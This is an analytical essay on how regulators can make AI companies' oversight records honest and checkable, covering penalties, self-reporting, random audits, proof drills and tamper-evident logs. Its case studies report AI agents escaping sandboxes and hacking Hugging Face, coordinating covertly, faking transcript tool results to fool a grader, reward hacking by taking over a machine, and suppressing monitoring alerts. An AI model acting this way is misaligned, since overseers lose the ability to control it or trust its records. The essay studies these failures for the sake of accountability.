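Large developers can face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking their own safety frameworks, so the wording of a framework partly determines what counts as a violation. For example, a company might promise in a draft framework that two senior engineers will read every serious alert within 24 hours. A lawyer might ask what will happen over the holidays and change the promise to "qualified staff will review alerts in a timely manner". If an alert then waits nine days, the company can argue that this was timely in the circumstances.

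Larger penalties make the vague version more attractive. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will miss the 24-hour deadline and that someone will prove it. The precise promise then costs it an average of $50,000 a year if the fine is $1 million, or $500,000 a year if the fine is $10 million. The vague promise costs almost nothing in either case. Companies may also have good reasons to be vague, because they can't predict which tests next year's models will need. Unclear wording can cause trouble whatever the motive, and OpenAI and its critics have already disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required.

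A log can have the opposite problem and contain so much that the important entry is hard to find. Suppose a system records 5 million events a day, and one entry shows that an engineer switched off the monitoring for 40 minutes. An auditor who reads 1,000 entries chosen at random has a 0.02% chance of seeing it. Search software would find the entry immediately if it were labelled "monitoring disabled", but probably not if it were labelled "configuration changed", a label it might share with thousands of harmless updates.

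It is hard to know how often companies bury entries like this on purpose. Engineers have an honest reason to record too much, because they can't tell in advance which events will matter. Deleting the entry would also be riskier for a dishonest company than burying it, since a gap in a log looks more suspicious than a long log.

Some records help a company in court by shifting blame to an employee. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify the person correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people tend to lose concentration when they passively watch a mostly reliable system, and that the driver became a "liability sponge" for failures in the system's design. A bank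 could use its loan log the same way, pointing to the user name beside a wrongful refusal without mentioning that it expected that employee to approve 300 recommendations a shift.

### What records are worth to the people who keep them

Most reasons for keeping a record have nothing to do with giving an inspector evidence. The investigators Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed described several. Staff leave, and their replacements need to know what happened. One investigator said that nobody can read 7,000 network addresses over the phone to someone who has to block them. A technical team can use an outsider's written recommendations to get funding from senior managers, and a year later the company can check whether it made the changes. Writing a report also helps investigators notice gaps and contradictions in their own work.

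Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough. Others disagreed, and investigators said lawyers often made mistakes or left things out when they passed on technical recommendations.

The risk of a later lawsuit can outweigh the benefit of writing a frank report. Suppose the report would save a company $200,000 by preventing repeated mistakes, but there is a 5% chance that an opponent will obtain it and use it to win an extra $10 million. The expected cost is $500,000, so the company is better off without the report. If the chance fell to 1%, the expected cost would be $100,000 and the report would be worth writing.

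Written dissent is especially likely to disappear when people expect an inspection. An engineer who objects in writing to a model's release gives managers a chance to reconsider and leaves a warning for whoever takes over. After an accident, the same note may be the best proof that the company knew of the danger. A court should take it seriously, because otherwise managers could ignore warnings without consequence. But if two companies ignored the same risk and only the one that had invited objections is penalized heavily, other companies will hold such discussions by phone to avoid leaving a record.

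Fearing lawsuits, lawyers also toned down some of the security assessments that companies commission before any attack, and one kept a damning assessment permanently in draft. But most interviewees thought companies would continue to commission these assessments, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers also said that if a client had a demanding regulator, they might request a final report after an attack to show that the client had responded properly.

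Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose a new privilege for documents about a company's response to a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share these documents with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. In return, it would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The privilege would not cover documents from before the attack.

A similar rule for AI would leave the original oversight logs open to inspection but let companies withhold later discussions of what went wrong. Victims and regulators would lose access to some of the most useful explanations. Schwarcz and colleagues accept that the privilege alone could weaken accountability, so whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how much evidence the company has to disclose.

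### A smaller penalty for admitting a violation

A government can also encourage candour by reducing the penalty for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence.

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies and inspects a random 10% of them each year, always recognises a violation, and imposes a $10 million penalty for each one. A company that breaks the rule expects to lose $1 million on average. The regulator now offers to charge $1 million, with no inspection, to any company that reports its own violation. Companies that would gain less than $1 million from breaking the rule still obey it, and those that would gain more still break it, so the number of violations stays the same. But the violators now have no reason to hide. (In practice the regulator would charge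 slightly less than $1 million, to make reporting the better choice.)

The regulator saves money because it no longer has to inspect the companies that confess. If 200 of 1,000 companies break the rule and confess, and an inspection costs $50,000, the regulator inspects 80 of the other 800 companies instead of 100 of the full 1,000, and saves $1 million a year. It still has to inspect companies that report nothing, because without that threat nobody would pay to confess.

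If inspectors miss 70% of violations, a company that hides one expects to lose only $300,000, so the penalty for confessing has to fall to that level. Inspectors may also wrongly condemn companies that obeyed the rule. Kaplow and Shavell note that everyone punished for a false report is then innocent, because the guilty have all confessed.

Processing the confessions also costs money. In the example, the savings disappear if collecting each penalty costs more than about $5,600, because the regulator now collects from all 200 violators instead of only the 20 it would have caught.

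Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people still fail to report violations. Some people don't know they have broken the law, some underestimate the penalty, and others know they are unusually unlikely to be caught. The discount for confessing, according to Kaplow and Shavell, is also often too small.

The discount for admitting a gap in oversight would have to be very large where inspections follow only after harm. In the earlier example of an AI company that skips oversight, a false record costs the company only $3,000 on average when the fine is capped at $1 million, so the penalty for admitting the gap could be no more than $3,000. Kaplow and Shavell's method preserves the existing deterrence, which in this case is very weak.

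A regulator also controls only its own penalty. If an admission would bring $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, a company that expects to lose $1 million by staying silent won't confess even if the regulator waives its penalty. To get the admission, the regulator also has to offer some confidentiality.

### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation keeps safety reports confidential and treats the people who file them leniently. An airline crash in 1974 revealed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme that invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards, including their own mistakes. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects the reports.

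The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the identity of people who send in safety reports. Each form has a strip with the sender's name. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it without keeping a copy, and removes identifying details from the report. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone. The exceptions are reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names included.

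The FAA may still learn of a mistake in some other way, such as from an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
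- The pilot can prove, usually with the stamped strip, that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have known about it.

These limits make it hard for pilots to use the programme to break rules deliberately. It covers only inadvertent violations, and AOPA notes that the finding of a violation stands even when the FAA waives the penalty. An earlier version offered broader protection, and Langhorne Bond, who led the FAA in the late 1970s, criticised it as "blanket immunity".

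The FAA reports no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management, but its account gives no estimate of how many accidents the reports have prevented. The programme is most relevant to mistakes by individual employees at AI companies, such as when an engineer discovers that a monitoring tool has covered only half the connections for a month. A company that deliberately skips oversight to save $5 million would fail the first condition.

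### When leniency becomes a licence

If the regulator of 1,000 companies charged only $100,000 for a confession instead of $1 million, any company that stood to gain $500,000 would break the rule and report itself.

A regulator that is too close to a company can also abuse a good scheme. The FAA has a separate programme that lets airlines avoid penalties by disclosing violations. In 2007 Southwest Airlines violated a mandatory safety order. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's maintenance inspector had encouraged the airline to disclose the violation through this programme. The FAA accepted the disclosure that March.

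The problem returned, and a later FAA investigation found that the agency's Southwest office had accepted several events that did not qualify for a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019. The office's failings went well beyond leniency, since it had also let the airline fly 88 aircraft without completing the required inspections.

Evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Their compliance and environmental performance improved afterwards, which suggests that they deserved the lighter enforcement they received. However, the companies chose to take part, so some may already have been improving. In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases only at sites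 without a history of violations.

Short and Toffel also found, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), that industrial sites were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the sites had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

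These findings show a problem with rewarding disclosure. Regulators reduced their scrutiny of the sites that had promised to police themselves, but close scrutiny was one of the conditions under which companies kept such promises. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by lowering the penalty for a gap that a company admits but still inspecting that company as often as before. It would give up some of the savings that Kaplow and Shavell describe. But the first AI safety laws are so new that regulators don't have the long compliance records they would need to judge which developers they could safely inspect less.

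## What AI companies' oversight records showed once someone looked

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI company's claims about oversight with what its staff and software recorded at the time. The fullest comparison so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps.

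### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its internal agents before the attack. According to AI News, the system gave the full record of each agent session, including the model's written reasoning, to another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. This monitor rated the severity of any problem within 30 minutes after a session ended and alerted safety and security staff if something looked wrong.

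The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no route to the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI said in its technical report that the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online, starting on July 8. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

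The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used Artifactory as a message board. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the messages. They counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

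Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its security staff to the agents, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. California's lawyers give a slightly different account, in which OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack about a week after it ended, and needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the link.

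### Warnings that OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's investigation turned up several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its importance |
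| June 27 | A tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and fixed the known flaw, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

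OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company adds that it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

All of this could have happened without a false log entry. An accurate log for June 27 could show that a tool raised an alert and that trained staff investigated it, found the cause and made a decision. An auditor who checked only whether staff responded to alerts would have been satisfied. To see that the decision was wrong, the auditor would have had to understand what agents with a shared message board might do next, much as a reviewer of the Nimrod safety case had to know that fuel could reach a hot pipe.

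The monitoring of the models' reasoning had a different weakness. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring had focused more on staff using models for coding than on research workloads such as ExploitGym. The description that AI News reported could therefore have been accurate for coding agents and still have misled readers about OpenAI's most dangerous tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but this incident is an easy test because OpenAI has since tuned its methods to recognise what happened in it.

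OpenAI also found behaviour in its stored records that it had not recognised during training. After the attack, the company searched the reasoning and actions from millions of old runs. It found that during one of the training runs behind the main model involved in the attack, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full system privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training software rewarded it for succeeding.

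This is good evidence for keeping detailed logs, since OpenAI could not have reconstructed these events without them. It is weaker evidence that keeping logs improves oversight, because the logs were in storage while the agents learned to misbehave.

### Agents that altered their own transcripts

In the Hugging Face incident, some of the false entries came from the agents, whereas the earlier sections assumed that false records come from people who want to mislead an inspector. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each task as intended, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence.

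Some agents succeeded in faking tool results on a small scale. One appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" instead. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the fakes they noticed were obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That claim is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts. However, an agent's preparations for a fake remained visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could still have caught the fake. Neither investigation found that the agents made much effort to fool people.

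A penalty for false records would not deter an agent that alters its transcript to pass a test, but it could give the company a reason to store logs where agents can't reach them. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. A gap caused by a restart may look much like a deliberate one.

### What the independent reviewers could examine

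OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in but did not pay them. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board, and access to researchers who could explain the data. Few companies have let outsiders see so much after an embarrassing failure.

OpenAI also limited the review by choosing its period, June 26 to July 13, which left out both the warning in May and the break-in to its own systems that it discovered on July 19. The agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

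The reviewers' visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. They spent six days there in total and revised their report significantly. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search later produced 1,196, including some they had already seen.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents doing the reading made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were analysing, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had lied.

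Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The review gives detailed evidence about what the agents did and why, but its terms kept it from assessing whether OpenAI's staff and safeguards had supervised them properly. On that question, readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings. It lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep an investigator's work out of court.

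### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it happened during a safety test and injured nobody, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but by then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and was investigating who was behind it.

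The first formal demand for OpenAI's records came on August 3, when the attorneys general of 15 other states, led by Iowa, told the company to preserve 11 categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). These included earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, its procedures for supervising tests, and any staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish the company if it lost the material. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and an end to tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking.

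The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over, but after receiving it the company could hardly claim it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. The attorneys general also cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If the report is right, some of the most useful evidence would be in logs that a company might ordinarily delete.

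At the end of September, California served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of a formal investigation into OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three allegations that bear directly on oversight records:

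- OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the state alleges, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".

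OpenAI rejects the state's account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned models and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the company also pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations.

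No court had ruled on these allegations by late November. On November 22 Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). According to OpenAI's own report, staff did see warnings, which supports part of the first allegation. Whether the company's assurances were misleading depends on their exact wording and on what readers would have thought they covered.

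The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because a loss of control might be a serious break-in or an agent briefly using a website it was supposed to avoid. If the state's third allegation is right, only OpenAI knows how many incidents were of each kind. A subpoena lets an outsider ask for the log, but the company still searches its own files and decides, at least at first, which documents answer the request. California can ask a judge to order fuller answers, but that takes time.

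Bonta's office brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. The office wants a court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement or each person misled. An order to change how the company tests its models could easily cost more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

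According to Boone, California's complaint notes that OpenAI disclosed another problem in October, during the investigation: agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### Anthropic's incidents, and inquiries in Washington and Brussels

Anthropic began disclosing similar incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. By September 9 it had reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

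The instructions therefore made a false claim about the test's safety, which the people who wrote them may well have believed. If auditors had asked staff whether the test was isolated, the staff could have honestly given the wrong answer. Auditors would have found the mistake if they had tried to open an outside website from the same computer.

Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. It needed a record of what the models saw and did to reach those conclusions. Whether stored transcripts first revealed the break-ins is less certain. The dates suggest that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look back through old tests, but Anthropic may have known about some of the incidents earlier. Only OpenAI's case clearly shows a company using stored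 transcripts to find important events it had missed at the time.

Both companies now face inquiries by regulators that can demand records. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

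The European Commission had also asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about whether the EU's reporting rules apply to the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had built that model for internal research and never intended to release it.

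### A safety promise that OpenAI called ambiguous

In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used only published documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under its framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

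OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. According to OpenAI, the safeguards are necessary only if a model has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. By then it had already written the promise and needed to show that it had kept it.

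Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found that the model did not, but acknowledged that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework wasn't ambiguous.

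The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The case is useful because an outsider found the possible violation within days, before any harm and without seeing any logs. A court could still find it hard to call OpenAI's statement false, because the company wrote the promise, interpreted it and chose the test for whether it applied. SB 53's exemption for statements made in good faith might also protect an honest misreading.

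### Two complaints about New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints.

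In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforces its law on automated hiring tools. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about the tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place.

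Applicants have little chance of noticing a violation, because a person who hears nothing after applying for a job doesn't know whether software rejected them, let alone whether anyone tested it for bias. A system that relies on complaints is likely to miss most violations, even if every complaint reaches the right office. The difference between one violation and 17 is a separate problem, because the department looked at the companies and still missed what the auditors found. More inspections would not have helped much if the inspectors didn't know what to look for.

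The law also lets an employer avoid its duties by claiming human oversight. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that it needs no bias audit, and it does not have to publish that reasoning.

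In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 bias audits. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided the law did not apply to them. An inspector would have to find out whether recruiters ever overrule the software, the same question that arises with the bank's loan approvals.

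### Uber's human reviewers

A Dutch court has ruled on a case in which Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers challenged the dismissals and demanded an explanation, because European data protection law restricts significant decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing. Uber replied that employees on a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone.

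The district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers more information about how it had made the decisions. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its human review. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying with the order.

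The Court of Appeal expected Uber to show that the Kraków employees' review was meaningful, and Uber's evidence fell short. The court did not need proof that the employees had clicked without looking. This makes weak records much easier to challenge, because a company is at a disadvantage if its records omit what the reviewer did. It also puts at risk a company whose staff reviewed each case carefully but wrote down only the result. In the earlier formula, inspectors would catch more false records but also condemn more true ones. Companies can reduce that risk by recording the reviewer's reasons and what the affected person said, provided they know in advance that a court will ask.

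The drivers also had support that most people lack, from a union and a campaign group. Their case took more than two years, including the appeal, and a job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software would probably give up much sooner.

### Why these records are not a fair sample

Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how many companies keep false oversight records. Suppose 1,000 companies claim to supervise their AI systems and 100 of them are lying. At the earlier chances of harm, 2% without oversight and 1% with it, two of the liars and nine of the honest companies would have an accident. An inspector who opened those 11 companies' records and judged them all correctly would find that 18% were false, compared with 10% across all 1,000 companies.

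The error can also go the other way if inspectors hear about an accident only when the company notices and discloses it. Suppose honest companies disclose 90% of their accidents and liars only 20%. Inspectors would then open about 20 honest records for every false one and conclude that about 5% of records were false, half the true figure. A company that monitors its systems well and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that doesn't know what its agents are doing.

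Denmark's tax agency avoided this problem by auditing people at random, but no regulator has yet audited AI companies' logs that way. The Hugging Face case reached investigators because the victim was a technology company that could detect and trace the attack. A smaller victim might never have noticed it. The case also can't show whether the prospect of inspection had made OpenAI's records more honest, because nobody knows what the company would have recorded without that prospect.

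In July 2026, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Within two months, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

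## Ways to make a logged claim checkable

A regulator could get a fair sample of AI companies' records by choosing them at random, as Denmark's tax agency did with tax returns. Random audits mainly raise the chance that someone opens a false record. Tamper-evident logs and better auditors raise the chance that whoever opens it recognises it as false, and whistleblowers can raise both chances.

### Random audits

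In the earlier example, a company that skipped oversight to save $5 million had a 1% chance of an inspection, because inspections happened only after an accident. Suppose inspectors instead opened 10% of all records, chosen at random, and still recognised 30% of the false ones they opened. A false record would then lead to a sanction 3% of the time instead of 0.3%. The sanction needed to make oversight the cheaper choice would fall from $1.67 billion to about $167 million. If inspectors recognised 90% of the false records they opened, about $56 million would be enough.

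| Records that officials open | Sanction needed if they recognise 30% of false records | Sanction needed if they recognise 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those at companies that have an accident | $1.67 billion | $556 million |
| 10%, at random | $167 million | $56 million |
| 50%, at random | $33 million | $11 million |
| All | $17 million | $5.6 million |

These figures assume that inspectors never condemn a true record. Such mistakes weaken random audits more than inspections after accidents, because careful companies face random audits as often as careless ones. If inspectors recognised 30% of false records but also condemned 10% of true ones, the sanction needed would rise by half under the 10% random audit, to $250 million, and by only a fifth under inspections after accidents, to $2 billion.

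The smallest sanction in the table is more than five times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Even if officials checked every record and never made a mistake, a company that faced a single $1 million fine would still gain by skipping $5 million worth of oversight. More inspections can deter that company only if it has something else to lose, such as customers, government contracts or permission to release a model.

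There are also very few frontier developers. If there were ten and a regulator audited one of them each year, a company would wait ten years on average for its turn. It would make more sense to visit every company and choose the records at random.

Suppose a company logs 10,000 human reviews a year and 5% of the entries are false. An inspector who draws 60 entries has a 95% chance of drawing at least one false one. The chance of catching at least one is 60% if the inspector recognises 30% of false entries, and 94% if the inspector recognises 90%. But an inspector who mistakes 1% of true entries for false ones would have a 45% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 60 at a completely honest company. A regulator should therefore look for a pattern before it punishes anyone. A small sample would also probably miss a single important entry in a long log.

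An experiment in India gives some reason for caution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories. The factories complied only slightly more. The working-paper version reports that inspectors cited these factories for violations more than twice as often as the others, but were no more likely to identify extreme polluters, with emissions at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties.

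When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

A regulator enforcing a new AI law doesn't yet have the experience to choose targets that well. Some random audits would help build that experience and show how common false records are. The regulator could then send most of its inspectors where it expected trouble and keep auditing a smaller random sample, so that no company could be sure of avoiding an audit.

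### Proof drills

A regulator can also test a company's records with a single case. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes that companies regularly practise reconstructing one recent decision that an AI system influenced. An examiner could ask for such a case during an inspection. The company would have to produce a file containing:

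- the information the system received, what it produced, what happened next and any changes a person made, all with times;
- the version of the system that was running, its instructions and main settings, and who had approved any important changes;
- where the key information behind the decision came from;
- who was responsible for reviewing the case, what checks took place and what the company changed afterwards.

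Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour deadline and adjusting it to the risk. A company that can't produce the file would have to fix the problem and take the test again, but the examiner would not treat the failure as proof of wrongdoing.

For the bank's loan decision, the file might show that the employee opened the application eight seconds before approving the refusal. A company that wanted to fake a careful review would have to make many details agree in a short time. Proof drills could therefore raise the probability of detection, although Bouzoukas does not measure how many false records they would catch.

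The examiner has to choose the case, or the company will pick one that makes it look good. Three days may be long enough to forge a convincing file, especially with an AI system to write it, so the examiner should compare at least part of the file with records that the company doesn't control.

If losing a file leads only to another test, a company has a good reason to lose any file showing that nobody reviewed the case. A regulator could forgive a first failure to produce a file and penalise repeated failures as heavily as an admitted gap in oversight.

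### Logs that show when someone has altered them

A company can make a log much harder to change later by linking its entries with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, and finding another text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

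Here is a chain of three entries, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent started | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14 Monitoring switched off | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 09:54 Monitoring switched on | a93b | 52d0 |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "Configuration changed". The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes e417, but entry 3 still contains the old one, a93b, so an inspector can see the mismatch. The person could hide this by putting e417 into entry 3, but that would change the fingerprint of entry 3. If the company had sent the original fingerprint, 52d0, to an outsider on the day, a comparison would expose the change. If it hadn't, the company could rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

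The chain does not protect against an entry that was false when it was written. If the engineer had switched off the monitoring at 09:14 and logged "Monitoring working normally", the chain would preserve the false entry and still look intact. It would also look intact if the engineer had logged nothing.

### When evidence from outside the log is indispensable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) explains what an auditor needs to confirm a claim about an AI agent, such as "a person approves every external email." Before the audit starts, the claim has to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's example covers emails with attachments that an agent sent outside a firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission that names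 the recipient and the attachment.

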